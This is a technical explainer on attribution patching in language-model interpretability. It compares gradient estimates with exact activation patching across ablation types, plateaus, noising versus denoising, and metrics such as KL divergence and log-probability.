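A change made in an early layer passes through more nonlinear functions than one made in a late layer, so Nanda expects attribution patching to work best near the end of a network, except on the residual stream. Zhang and Wang's estimates of L₃, the limit on how fast the curvature can change, seem to support him, since they fell about 650-fold between GPT-2's first layer and its last.

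Growth in the residual stream may also contribute to the decline in L₃, along with the shorter route to the output. The stream tends to grow as layers add to it, and *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) cites earlier observations of this. Each further derivative of layer normalization brings another factor of 1/r, so normalization's contribution to L₃ falls with the cube of the stream's length. If all of L₃ came from normalization, a stream between eight and nine times as long would explain the whole decline in GPT-2.

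Gemma-2-2B is a problem for both explanations. Its later layers also have a shorter route to the output, yet the median estimate of L₃ stayed between about 0.0001 and 0.0009 throughout the network. Isolated values reached 0.70 in layer 3 and 0.42 in layer 7. Zhang and Wang suggest that Gemma's different attention and MLP designs spread the nonlinearity more evenly across layers, but didn't test this.

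The error itself does not always decline with depth either. On the name task in Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, Zhang and Wang found the largest errors in layers 11 to 15, which contain the heads that perform the task. More layers follow the earlier heads, but patching those heads may change little that the task depends on.

### Plateaus in activation space

Experiments that move the residual stream from one prompt's value to another's often find more abrupt changes than the gradual build-up of error that the cubic bound can suggest. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) made this move in 50 steps, after the first layer at the last position of the prompt, and measured how far the final residual stream had moved from its original value.

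In Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model, the result depended on the pair of prompts. When the last word of "She opened the dusty book and a cloud of mist" changed to "dust", the output moved at a nearly constant rate. When the last word of "The house at the end of the street was very" changed to "in", the output hardly moved at first, changed sharply partway along, and then hardly moved again. The flat stretches are called plateaus. The logit difference between the two prompts' top predictions followed a similar curve, so the jump also affects the kind of metric that attribution patching uses.

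Attribution patching normally compares prompts that call for different answers, and such pairs can produce a jump even when their wording is almost identical. One pair with plateaus differed only in "call her" and "call him", for which the model's top predictions were "mom" and a full stop, respectively. The contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs was weaker in larger Qwen2 models. Janiak and colleagues suggest that more capable models distinguish more finely even between very similar prompts.

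They also tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump was sharper in larger models and grew sharper during training, while untrained models responded almost linearly. Starting from layer 7 instead of the first layer made the curve smoother but didn't remove the jump.

A metric that follows a sigmoid with a steep middle, such as 1/(1 + e^(−10(t − 0.5))), illustrates how a plateau affects the linear estimate. Here *t* is the fraction of the gap covered.

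| Fraction of the gap | Linear estimate | True change | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 1/4 | 0.017 | 0.069 | 0.053 |
| 1/2 | 0.033 | 0.493 | 0.460 |
| 1 | 0.066 | 0.987 | 0.920 |

Successive doublings of the activation change multiply the error by about 6.6, 8.8 and 2.0, not by 4 each time. Over the full gap, the estimate is only 7% of the effect, and adding the quadratic term raises this to 40%. Taylor's theorem still holds because the curve is smooth, but the steep section makes L₃ so large that the bound on the remainder is about 21, even though the metric can never change by more than 1. Measuring curvature at only a few points could also miss a narrow jump and greatly underestimate L₃.

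*Activation plateaus: where and how they emerge* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) traced the jumps to particular parts of GPT-2 Large. Plateaus became flatter and the boundary between them sharper with more layers between the patch and the measurement. When the number of layers was held fixed, early layers sharpened the boundary more than late ones. This is more direct evidence for the effect of remaining layers than the trend in L₃, because the experiment varied the number of layers separately from their position.

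Shinkle and Heimersheim then held the outputs of either the attention layers or the MLP layers constant while the patch varied. Holding attention constant made little difference, but holding the MLP layers constant removed the plateaus. The plateaus also remained in a copy of the model retrained without layer normalization. That copy may have kept behavior learned with normalization, but the result suggests that the residual stream's errors have more than one source. Treating the normalization factor as a constant might help near the output, but it wouldn't remove a jump that dozens of MLP layers produce together.

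These experiments apply less directly to patching a single attention head, because they replace the whole residual stream at one position, often with its value from an unrelated prompt. Patching one head's output moves the stream a much shorter distance. If the stream stays on the same plateau, both the true effect and the estimate are small. The estimate fails when a modest change crosses a boundary, and the gradient on the plateau is a poor indicator of how close that boundary is.

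The four studies that provide evidence for plateaus are also not fully independent, since Heimersheim is an author of all of them. Janiak and colleagues saw similar curves in several other model families but named Gemma as an exception. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B, but they rotated activations at constant length instead of following a straight path between the activations of two prompts.

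## How do zero ablation, averages and swapped tokens compare?

The choice of replacement for a component's activation sets the length and direction of the gap δ. On the same head and prompt, attribution patching can be accurate when the replacement comes from a similar prompt and inaccurate when it is a vector of zeros.

### The gap for each replacement

Let a(x) be the component's activation on prompt *x*, and let μ be its average over a dataset of prompts. The common replacements then have these gaps:

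| Method | Replacement | Gap δ |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | −a(x) |
| Mean ablation | μ | μ − a(x) |
| Resample ablation | a(x′), where x′ is a random prompt from the dataset | a(x′) − a(x) |
| Token swap | a(x*), where x* is the same prompt with a few words changed | a(x*) − a(x) |
| Noise | a(x) + ε, where ε is random | ε |

Some researchers instead add noise to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens. The gap at a later component is then the difference between its activations in two runs, as with a token swap.

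*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls zero, mean and resample ablation "total" because the replacement holds no information about the original prompt. It calls a token swap "partial" because the swapped prompt keeps most of the original words, so its activations can still hold information about them.

Suppose a head outputs (4, 2, −1) on the clean prompt, (1, 3, 1) on a random prompt, and (4, 2, 1) after a name swap. Suppose also that its dataset average is (3, 1, 1) and the gradient of the metric is (0.5, 0.25, −0.5).

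| Method | Gap δ | Length | Linear estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | (−4, −2, 1) | 4.6 | −3.00 |
| Mean ablation | (−1, −1, 2) | 2.4 | −1.75 |
| Resample ablation | (−3, 1, 2) | 3.7 | −2.25 |
| Token swap | (0, 0, 2) | 2.0 | −1.00 |

The name swap changes only the third entry, so the first two contribute nothing to its estimate. The zero-ablation gap is the mean-ablation gap minus μ. Zero ablation therefore removes the head's average output as well as the part specific to this prompt.

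The order of the lengths in this example can change for other activations. Let *V* be the average squared distance between a(x) and μ. The root-mean-square length of the gap is √V for mean ablation, √(2V) for resample ablation and √(‖μ‖² + V) for zero ablation. Zero ablation therefore has a longer typical gap than resampling only if ‖μ‖² is greater than *V*, which means the average activation is long compared with the variation around it.

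If the swapped prompts follow the same distribution as the originals, a token swap produces a gap of typical length √(2V(1 − ρ)). Here ρ measures how similarly the two prompts in a pair move the activation away from its average. It is 1 if the two activations are always identical and 0 if they are unrelated. When ρ exceeds one half, a token swap typically changes the activation less than replacing it with the average does.

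A linear method also gives the same estimate for mean ablation and resampling when the signed estimates are averaged over many random prompts. The average of ∇M(a) · (a(x′) − a) is ∇M(a) · (μ − a), which is the estimate for mean ablation. The true effects can differ. Suppose the metric is a², and the activation is 1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half. From a starting activation of 1, mean ablation lowers the metric by 1, while resampling never changes it. The average linear estimate is −2 for both.

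Attribution patching does even worse when noise is added directly to the activation. If the noise averages zero, so does the linear estimate, and the average true effect comes from curvature. If the noise is also independent and equally strong in every entry, this average effect is, to second order, half the noise variance times the sum of the diagonal entries of *H*. Attribution patching therefore cannot estimate the average effect, even when the noise is weak.

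### Gradient times activation

For zero ablation, the first-order estimate is

Δ̂ = −∇M(a) · a,

or minus the gradient times the activation. This formula is older than attribution patching. It comes from pruning, in which engineers remove parts of a network to make it smaller and faster.

Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, used it on image-recognition networks. They estimated how much the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) would change if they set a feature map to zero. A feature map is the output of one filter across the whole image. For a single output *h*, the first-order change in the loss *C* is −h · ∂C/∂h. They scored each map by averaging h · ∂C/∂h over its positions and taking the absolute value.

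Molchanov and colleagues also gave the error of this approximation as *h*²/2 times the second derivative at some point between 0 and *h*. They left it out mainly because it takes too much compute to calculate, and partly because they expected ReLU to keep it small. Their point about ReLU gives little reason to expect a small error for attention heads in a transformer, whose outputs later pass through softmax and layer normalization.

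Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, derived the same score for attention heads differently. They multiplied each head's output by a mask variable that is 1 in normal use and 0 when the head is off. By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss with respect to the mask at 1 is the head's output times the gradient at that output. Zero ablation changes the mask from 1 to 0, and the estimate assumes that the slope stays constant between those values. Michel et al. averaged the absolute value of the score over the data because positive and negative contributions would otherwise cancel.

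Michel and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring heads first and pruned 20% of the heads from a translation model and 40% from BERT with no noticeable loss of performance. Pruning by score worked better than pruning by the measured effect of removing each head alone. This doesn't show that the score estimates individual effects accurately, because the test removes many heads together. The individual effects were also mostly too small to measure reliably. In the translation model's encoder, removing one head made a statistically significant difference for only 8 of 96 heads, and for half of those, removal improved the translations.

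Zero is the natural replacement value when pruning, because the engineer will actually delete the component. A researcher studying what a component contributes on one prompt doesn't have that reason to use zero.

### A misleading experiment or a poor estimate

Zero ablation has two possible problems, and either can occur without the other. First, zeros can be off-distribution, meaning unlike any activation the model produces on real inputs, so the exact patching result may reveal little about how the model normally works. Second, zeros can be far from the current activation, which makes the gradient a poor estimate of the exact result.

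Zero ablation can show a large effect even for a component that outputs 5 on every prompt. If the metric is 2a − 7, where a is the component's output, zero ablation lowers the metric from 3 to −7. The gradient is 2 and the gap is −5, so attribution patching estimates a change of −10, which is exactly right. But the component carries no information about the prompt, and resampling its output from another prompt would change nothing. The large effect therefore supports the conclusion that the model depends on the component's constant output, but not that the component identifies "Mary".

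By contrast, attribution patching can fail with swapped tokens when attention is saturated. Kramár and colleagues ranked the attention components of Pythia-12B by their exact effects on a prompt pair and compared this with the ranking from attribution patching. Attribution patching gave low ranks to many keys and queries with large effects. In many of these cases, the patch had substantially changed the attention weights. The replacements came from an ordinary prompt, so the gradient failed without any unnatural activation value. Kramár and colleagues' definition of a component's effect excludes zeros and averages because the replacement always comes from a reference prompt.

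A replacement from a real prompt can still put the model in a state that no real prompt would produce, because the rest of the network keeps its clean values. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometric proof. If the natural activations fill a disc of radius *r* around the origin, the points (*r*, 0) and (0, *r*) are both natural. Combining the first coordinate of (*r*, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, *r*) gives (*r*, *r*), which is 1.41*r* from the centre and so outside the disc. The paper shows that some combination of natural points falls outside almost any shape except a box with sides parallel to the axes.

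Grant and colleagues also measured this in practice for three methods: adding an average difference between two groups of activations, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and Distributed Alignment Search, a learned form of patching. All three produced activations that were further from the natural distribution than natural samples were from one another. They stress that this alone doesn't invalidate the methods.

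Some unnatural changes are harmless. If an activation *h* affects later layers only through a weight matrix *W*, and *W* maps a change *v* to zero, then W(h + v) = Wh and nothing downstream changes. The slope along *v* is also zero, so attribution patching correctly predicts no effect. A change is harmful when it activates a pathway that real inputs never use. Grant and colleagues warn that such a pathway can even produce the output the researcher's hypothesis predicts.

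When both objections apply, the gradient may describe the model's normal behavior better than the exact patch does. Suppose a component's activation a naturally lies between 1 and 3, and the metric is a + 10 · ReLU(0.5 − a), so the ReLU term is zero for every natural value. Zero ablation from a = 2 makes that term positive and raises the metric from 2 to 5, which suggests that the component normally suppresses the answer. The linear estimate of the change is −2, which correctly reflects that higher natural values raise the metric. An accuracy test that uses exact patching as its reference would still give this estimate an error of 5.

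### Noise and token swaps

Zhang and Nanda (2023) give evidence in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that an off-distribution corruption can distort exact patching. They compared swapping tokens with adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the key words. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings, so it was much larger than the usual differences between tokens. In both cases, they restored clean activations to the corrupted run one component or group of layers at a time.

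On the name task in GPT-2 small, heads known as name movers copy the answer from earlier in the sentence. On clean prompts, these heads gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. After a token swap, they attended in the same way but to the other name. After noise was added, they split their attention between the two names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21.

Zhang and Nanda then restored the values of the heads that guide the name movers. This brought the logit difference back to 1.04 after a token swap but only 0.49 after noise, on a scale where 0 is the corrupted result and 1 is the clean result. The noise had therefore disrupted more than the information those heads carry. Patching with noise also suggested that head 10 in layer 0 harms performance, although earlier work had found that it helps. This head reads the noisy embeddings almost directly.

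The choice of corruption also affected a well-known result about where models recall facts. Restoring groups of five MLP layers in GPT-2 XL gave a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely visible with token swaps. Across different group sizes, it was two to five times higher with noise. For some arithmetic tasks in another model, though, token swaps gave the sharper peak. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence for off-distribution behavior tentative, and they recommend token swaps whenever suitable words exist.

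These experiments used exact patching, so they don't measure how accurately a gradient would have estimated the results. A token swap gives the corrupted run natural activations, but the patched run still mixes activations from two prompts.

### Measured errors

Zhang and Wang measured attribution patching's median relative error on attention heads for several kinds of replacement.

| Model and prompts | Zeros | Resampling | Random token |
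|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, name task | 13.2% | 4.9% | – |
| Pythia-410M, name task | 9.4% | 13.3% | – |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual completion | 19.2% | 17.0% | – |
| Gemma-2-2B, additional test | 18.3% | 16.1% | 7.4% |
| Pythia-1B, additional test | 13.8% | 12.8% | 42.6% |

Zero ablation gave a larger error than resampling in four of the five comparisons, but the difference was large only in GPT-2, where the error was 2.7 times as high. In Gemma and Pythia-1B, it was 8 to 14% higher in relative terms. In Pythia-410M, resampling gave the larger error. These results don't support a general rule that zero ablation is much harder to estimate than resampling.

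Random tokens gave the smallest error in Gemma but also the largest error in the table. This method changes only one token, whereas resampling takes activations from a different prompt, so the gap at most heads is probably shorter with random tokens. That may explain the low error in Gemma, even though a random word usually turns the prompt into nonsense.

The 42.6% for Pythia-1B is an outlier. That run contains only 320 measurements, and Zhang and Wang report that its gaps were unusually long. Adding the quadratic term lowered the median error only to 34.0%, as one would expect if the gaps were too long for a second-order approximation to be accurate.

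Gap length is also the obvious explanation for the rest of the table, but the published figures aren't detailed enough to confirm it, because Zhang and Wang give median gap lengths for heads in GPT-2 and Gemma without splitting them by kind of replacement. A relative error 2.7 times as large would imply a gap 2.7 times as long if zeros and resampled values lay in the same direction from the clean activation and the quadratic term dominated. But the directions differ, so the slope and curvature along the gap can differ too.

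The reversal in Pythia-410M would make sense if its heads had short average outputs and large variation between prompts, because resampling would then have the longer typical gap. Measuring the gap length separately for each of the two replacements would be enough to check this.

Relative error also depends on the size of the true effect. Zero ablation might have larger true effects than resampling, and the same percentage would then mean a larger absolute error. The published medians do not show how much of each difference comes from the absolute error and how much from the size of the effect.

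The table has no results for mean ablation or the usual name swap. Zhang and Wang found an 18% error for name swaps in GPT-2 in their main comparison, but that figure can't be compared with these medians because it covers only the five heads with the largest effects.

Zhang and Wang separately tested one natural token swap, changing the subject of a factual prompt (for example, from "The Eiffel Tower is located in" to "The Colosseum is located in"). Over 49 prompts, the mean absolute error per head was 0.0034 in GPT-2 and 0.0027 in Pythia-410M. Adding the quadratic term reduced these errors by 54% and 59%, so curvature at the clean activation accounts for much of the error, but more than 40% remains.

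They state that these swaps give larger and more structured gaps than a single random token does, because several token positions change. But they don't report the lengths of the gaps. They also omit the average size of the true effects, which is needed to convert the absolute errors into percentages. The test establishes that a second-order correction helps on meaningful swaps, but leaves open whether attribution patching is more accurate for such swaps than for zero ablation.

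### What close prompt pairs leave out

A similar pair of prompts keeps the activation gap small because most features are the same in both. For example, the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both landmarks, and the answer to both prompts is a place. A component that detects that a place should come next has nearly the same output on both prompts, so its gap is close to zero. Its exact and estimated effects are therefore also close to zero, even if the model could not answer without it.

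Better gradients cannot fix this, because exact activation patching gives the same result. Whether it is a fault depends on what the researcher wants to explain. Zhang and Nanda argue that a head that raises the scores of all names equally should not count as part of the circuit for choosing between two names. A researcher who wants to explain the whole prediction would need to include it.

Even within one task, results depend on which token is swapped. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second mention of the repeated name, patching with the logit difference detected only one of the three name mover heads. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they changed the two names at the start of the sentence instead, almost every technique they tried detected all three. They suggest that the first swap traces which name is repeated,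 while the second traces the names themselves. They recommend trying several swaps, since each reveals how the model processes different information.

Averages can also miss signals that all the prompts share. If a researcher computes μ only over prompts from the name task, μ retains whatever the component outputs on all of them, including any signal that a name should come next. Averaging over general text removes more of this shared signal but usually puts the replacement further from the clean activation.

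Close pairs are also hard to construct for many behaviors, because the two prompts need matching token positions and someone has to decide which words carry the relevant information. Li and Janson propose optimal ablation as an alternative. It replaces the component's activation with a single constant a* for all prompts, chosen to keep the model's predictions as close as possible to its original ones. The gap is then a* − a(x).

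Li and Janson argue that a replacement can harm the model by deleting information the model needs or by inserting misleading information, which they call spoofing. Zero, mean and resample ablation delete all the information the component carries about the prompt. Optimal ablation does too, and by definition it does no more harm on average than any of them. They therefore attribute all the extra harm from the other methods to spoofing.

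The comparison covered attention heads and MLP layers in GPT-2 small. The token swap replaced all the names in the sentence with random ones.

| Method | Effect of optimal ablation as a share of this method's effect (median) | Rank correlation with token swap |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean ablation | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample ablation | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal ablation | 100% | 0.907 |

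Li and Janson attribute about nine tenths of the typical effect of zero ablation to inserting misleading information. Resampling also seems to disturb the model more than using the average does, even though resampled values come from real prompts and the average may not match any real activation. A resampled value can carry specific, wrong information about the sentence, such as another name.

The claim that optimal ablation minimizes spoofing is based on its small effect on the predictions. The definition doesn't require the constant to be close to natural activations, so the constant could in principle preserve the predictions through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

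These results also don't show which replacement works best with gradients. Li and Janson measured how far the predictions moved from those of the original model. Like the Kullback–Leibler divergence, this metric has a zero gradient on the clean run, so attribution patching would need a different metric. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues used optimal constants as replacement activations for circuit discovery in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods. They started each constant at the component's average over the task and trained it for up to 1,000 steps. Each component needs its own constant, which can be reused for every prompt in the task. Training the constants would add substantial initial computation to attribution patching, which otherwise needs only three passes per prompt pair.

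## What changes when the gradient comes from the corrupted run?

A patched run combines activations from two prompts. The component takes its value from one prompt, and everything that doesn't depend on the component comes from the other. For each component, a pair of prompts therefore gives four possible states of the model:

| | Component has its clean value | Component has its corrupted value |
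|---|---|---|
| Rest of the run is clean | Clean run | Result of noising |
| Rest of the run is corrupted | Result of denoising | Corrupted run |

"The rest of the run" doesn't include the layers that respond to the component, since they recompute whenever its value changes.

Noising moves from left to right along the top row, and denoising moves from right to left along the bottom row. Both change the component's activation by the same distance, but the rest of the model runs on the clean prompt in noising and on the corrupted prompt in denoising.

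One backward pass on the clean run gives the slope at the start of noising for every component, and one on the corrupted run gives the slope at the start of denoising. The end states are different for each component. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so noising them one at a time produces 144 states, each with a single head at its corrupted value. Getting the gradient at all of these states would take 144 forward and backward passes. There would be little point, because the forward passes alone give the exact effects.

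Multiplying the corrupted run's gradient by the noising gap estimates the denoising effect with its sign reversed, so it is a mistake to treat the corrupted run as the endpoint of noising.

The two rows coincide for a few components. If the prompts differ in only one word, replacing that word's embedding turns the whole clean run into the corrupted run. At the other end of the network, the prediction depends only on the final residual stream at the last position. Nanda notes that patching results in these two places are unsurprising for the same reasons. Noising and denoising follow the same path in opposite directions only in cases like these.

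### When the output needs both parts, or either one

Write M(1, 1) for the metric on the clean run and M(0, 0) for the metric on the corrupted run. The first number refers to the component and the second to the rest of the run. Noising then changes the metric by M(0, 1) − M(1, 1), and denoising changes it by M(1, 0) − M(0, 0). The two changes add up to

−[M(1, 1) − M(0, 1) − M(1, 0) + M(0, 0)].

The expression in brackets is the interaction between the component and its surroundings. It measures how much more the component's clean value adds to the metric when the rest of the run is clean than when it is corrupted. Noising is exactly the reverse of denoising only if this interaction is zero.

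Two versions of Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuit show how the gradient can depend on which run it comes from. Each has two inputs, *x* and *y*, which equal 1 on the clean run and 0 on the corrupted run. In the first circuit the metric is *xy*, so the output needs both inputs. In the second it is *x* + *y* − *xy*, so either input is enough. The slope with respect to *x* is *y* in the first circuit and 1 − *y* in the second.

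| Metric | Patch on *x* | Slope at the start | Linear estimate | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *xy* | Noising (1 to 0) | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| *xy* | Denoising (0 to 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x + y − xy | Noising (1 to 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x + y − xy | Denoising (0 to 1) | 1 | +1 | +1 |

All four estimates are exact because each metric is linear in *x* when *y* is fixed. Even so, the clean run's gradient gives *x* a large score in the first circuit and zero in the second, while the corrupted run's gradient does the opposite. The scores differ because noising and denoising are different interventions, so a more accurate approximation would not remove the difference.

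Using the corrupted run's gradient gives large errors here. In the first circuit, it predicts that noising *x* will change the metric by 0, when the true change is −1. In the second, it predicts a change of −1, when the true change is 0. A second-order correction along the gap wouldn't help, because the curvature in *x* alone is zero. The errors come from the mixed second derivative in *x* and *y*, which is 1 in the first circuit and −1 in the second.

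Attention heads contain the first kind of circuit, because they multiply an attention weight by the content at the position they read. Suppose the weight on one position is 0.9 in the clean run and 0.1 in the corrupted run, and the content there is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Noising the content then lowers the head's output by 0.9, and denoising it raises the output by 0.1. The slope with respect to the content is the attention weight, so both estimates are again exact. An earlier component that acts only through this content would get a score nine times as large from the clean run as from the corrupted run.

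Nanda gives a similar account of the name mover heads, which copy the answer in the name task. Such a head has to combine the information that "John" is the repeated name with the position of each name. If the prompts differ only in the second name, the positions are right in both runs, and patching in the information about repetition is enough to change the answer. If the corrupted prompt uses different names throughout, the same patch fails because the positions are also wrong.

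Redundancy produces the second kind of circuit. If several heads supply the same information and its effect quickly levels off, denoising any one of them can restore much of the logit difference, even though the model doesn't need that particular head. Nanda expects this in models trained with attention dropout, which randomly sets attention weights to zero. A model that stored an important connection in one head would often lose it, so training favors spreading the connection over several heads. He believes GPT-2 was trained this way and reports anecdotally that newer models without dropout still have some redundancy.

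### Prompt sets that work in both directions

The choice of run doesn't affect the average size of the scores if a dataset contains every pair in both orders. Suppose the prompt whose answer is "Mary" is clean. Denoising then means running the "John" prompt and inserting an activation from the "Mary" prompt. After the labels are swapped, noising is the same patch on the same run, and only the sign of the metric changes, because "John" is now the right answer.

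Over the whole dataset, the average noising effect is therefore exactly the negative of the average denoising effect. The same holds for the two linear estimates. A head can still have different noising and denoising effects on a single pair, but these differences cancel in the average.

This symmetry makes denoising scores harder to interpret. Suppose the logit difference is −3 on the corrupted run and 3 on the clean run. A patch that only lowers the corrupted answer's logit until both names are equal raises the difference to 0. That counts as half of a full recovery, although the patch has added no support for "Mary". Nanda warns about this problem with exact patching, and it applies equally to gradients from the corrupted run, which combine added support for one name with lost support for the other.

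He considers factual prompts more informative. If an activation from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower raises the logit for "Paris" on a prompt about the Colosseum, general damage is unlikely to be the cause, because Paris is only one of many possible cities.

### Concave curves

A gradient from the right run can still give a wrong estimate if the metric is nonlinear across the gap. Let *m*(*t*) be the metric when the component's activation has moved a fraction *t* of the way across the gap. If *m* is concave, its slope falls as *t* increases. The estimate uses the slope at *t* = 0, so it exceeds the true change.

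For example, the curve m(t) = 2t − t² starts with a slope of 2 and ends with a slope of 0. The estimate is 2, but the metric rises by only 1. When a curve with the same downward bend is falling, the estimate is too small in size. The curve m(t) = −t² falls by 1, but its slope at the start is 0, so the estimate is 0.

In 2023, Syed and colleagues compared clean-run estimates with exact patching on the docstring task, in which a model completes the documentation of a Python function. They chose this task because the model was small enough to patch every edge exactly. The agreement was weak: a straight line fitted to the estimates explained 27% of the variation in the exact effects (R² = 0.27). The line had a slope of 0.531, and they concluded that attribution patching overestimated effects by about a factor of two.

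The slope doesn't support that conclusion. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations. The correlation here is √0.27, or about 0.52, so the exact effects and the estimates must have almost the same standard deviation. Estimates with the right overall scale but a lot of scatter would give the same line. Swapping the two variables would give a slope of 0.27/0.531, or about 0.51, and the same reasoning would then suggest that the estimates were half as large as they should be.

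The interpolation test by Syed and colleagues gives better evidence of overestimation, at least for the highest scores. They moved the edge with the highest estimate step by step. Corrupting it slightly improved the model's performance, but by less than the gradient estimate. The curve was concave, as it was for the other outlying edges they examined.

However, these edges were chosen for their high estimates, and the highest estimates tend to be overestimates, so the test doesn't show that most curves in the model are concave.

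The scores were still useful despite poor agreement on the size of effects. On two of three tasks, Syed and colleagues recovered known circuits better with attribution patching than with ACDC, an automated method that uses exact patching. An inflated score does no harm in such a test if the edge belongs to the circuit. On the docstring task, they improved the result by running ACDC on the edges that attribution patching kept.

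### Metrics that are flat on the clean run

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the extreme case of a metric that works on one run and not on the other. Researchers like this metric because it suits any task, since nobody has to choose a right and a wrong answer. If *p* is the clean distribution over next words and *q* is the distribution after the patch, the divergence is

D = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ).

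On the clean run, *q* equals *p*, so the derivative of *D* with respect to the logit of each word *i*, qᵢ − pᵢ, is zero. The backward pass multiplies these zeros by the derivatives of earlier layers, so every component's gradient is also zero.

Suppose the model chooses between two words and noising a head reduces the logit difference from 2 to 0. The probability of the right word falls from 0.88 to 0.50, and the divergence rises from 0 to 0.33. Attribution patching estimates no change in the divergence because the entire effect comes from curvature. Adding the quadratic term raises the estimate to 0.21, nearly two thirds of the actual change.

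On the corrupted run, the same metric has a nonzero slope because the output differs from the clean output. Suppose the corrupted run has a logit difference of 0 and denoising the head restores it to 2. The slope at 0 is −0.38, so the linear estimate is that the divergence falls by 0.76. It actually falls by 0.33, to its minimum of zero, so in this example the corrupted run's gradient gives an estimate for denoising that is more than twice the true effect.

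*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) avoids the zero gradient by taking gradients on blends of the clean and corrupted inputs. Measuring divergence from the corrupted output rather than the clean one would only move the zero gradient to the corrupted run.

### Saturation at either end

Log-probability can have a milder form of the same problem. The slope of a word's log-probability with respect to its own logit is one minus the word's probability, so it is close to zero when the model is confident in that word. A model is more likely to be confident in the right answer on the clean run than on the corrupted run.

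Suppose again that the model chooses between two words and that the metric is the log-probability of the correct word for the clean prompt. The logit difference is 4 on the clean run and −4 on the corrupted run, and patching a component near the output moves the difference from one value to the other.

| Patch | Slope at the start | Linear estimate | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noising, from 4 to −4 | 0.018 | −0.14 | −4.00 |
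| Denoising, from −4 to 4 | 0.982 | +7.86 | +4.00 |

Noising starts in a saturated region, and the estimate misses 96% of the effect. Denoising starts outside that region and ends inside it, and the estimate is almost twice the true effect.

Both estimates would be exact if the metric were the logit difference. Kramár and colleagues nevertheless used log-probability in their main experiments. They acknowledge that the logit difference might favour attribution patching because it is linear in the final logits. But they object that it depends on which wrong answer the researcher chooses, and that choice may mean little when several continuations are plausible.

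In this example, noising and denoising follow the same curve in opposite directions, but inside the network they usually follow different curves. For instance, a head's attention weight on one position might be the sigmoid of *qk* − 4, where the query *q* and the key *k* are both 3 on the clean run and 1 on the corrupted run.

| State | Query | Key | Attention weight | Slope with respect to the key |
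|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 3 | 3 | 0.993 | 0.020 |
| Key noised | 3 | 1 | 0.269 | 0.590 |
| Key denoised | 1 | 3 | 0.269 | 0.197 |
| Corrupted run | 1 | 1 | 0.047 | 0.045 |

Noising the key lowers the attention weight by 0.724, but the clean run's gradient predicts a fall of only 0.040. Denoising the key raises the weight by 0.222, and the corrupted run's gradient predicts a rise of 0.090. Both estimates are too small because the sigmoid is fairly flat at both starting points.

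The corrupted run's slope is also a poor substitute for the slope at the far end of the noising move, which is 13 times as large. Part of the difference comes from the query, which multiplies the slope and is three times as large in the noised state. So a researcher who suspects saturation is hiding effects on the clean run can't rely on the corrupted run to reveal them.

There is also no general reason to expect the corrupted run to be less saturated. In Zhang and Nanda's experiments on the name task, the name movers attended to the wrong name after a token swap just as they had attended to the right one.

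### Why a missed component costs more than a false alarm

Saturation can make an effect look too small or too large. Nanda considers the overestimate from a patch that ends in a saturated region acceptable, because exact patching of the top-ranked components catches scores that are too high but not scores that are too low.

Suppose a researcher ranks 10,000 components and patches the top 100 exactly. If an unimportant component wrongly ranks 40th, the researcher wastes one forward pass, but if an important one wrongly ranks 5,000th, finding it would take another 4,900 passes.

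False alarms are still a problem if there are many of them. Kramár and colleagues point out that inflated scores slow down checking and can push important components beyond the checking budget, so those components are missed.

This argument doesn't justify using the corrupted run's gradient to search for noising effects. The clean run's gradient may give a redundant head a score of zero, which is correct for noising. The corrupted run's gradient might rank the head near the top, but an exact noising test would then rule it out. The researcher would need an exact denoising test to confirm the effect behind the high score.

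### Evidence on denoising

There is little direct evidence on how well attribution patching estimates denoising. Kramár and colleagues describe denoising as a different use of patching that may give "moderately different results", and they leave a thorough study to future work. In a preliminary test on the name task in Pythia-12B, they compared the ranking of attention components from AtP*, their corrected version of attribution patching, with the ranking from exact patching.

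The ranking looked notably worse when effects were evaluated by denoising instead of noising, and the difference was not satisfactorily explained. Changing the metric seemed to matter much less, since noising gave similar results for all three metrics tested.

One possible explanation is that the estimates and the test measured different effects. Kramár and colleagues say they evaluated the effects by denoising, which leaves open whether they also took the gradients on the corrupted run. If they kept the clean run's gradients, they were comparing estimates of noising with exact results for denoising. The two would disagree wherever components interact, even with no approximation error.

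The prompts may also have contributed. The test used 120 pairs of prompts built from six names. A typical clean prompt was "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to", and its corrupted version replaced the second "Michael" with "Ashley". The two prompts aren't interchangeable, because only the clean one repeats a name that the model has to rule out. If the model needs several components together to rule out a name, restoring just one of them may have almost no effect. When many effects are tiny, even small errors make their ranking hard to predict.

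Measuring both exact effects and both estimates on the same prompt pairs would distinguish between these explanations. If each estimate ranked components well for its own intervention but badly for the other, the problem would be a mismatch between estimate and intervention. If the corrupted run's estimates ranked even denoising effects badly, the approximation itself would be worse at the corrupted run.

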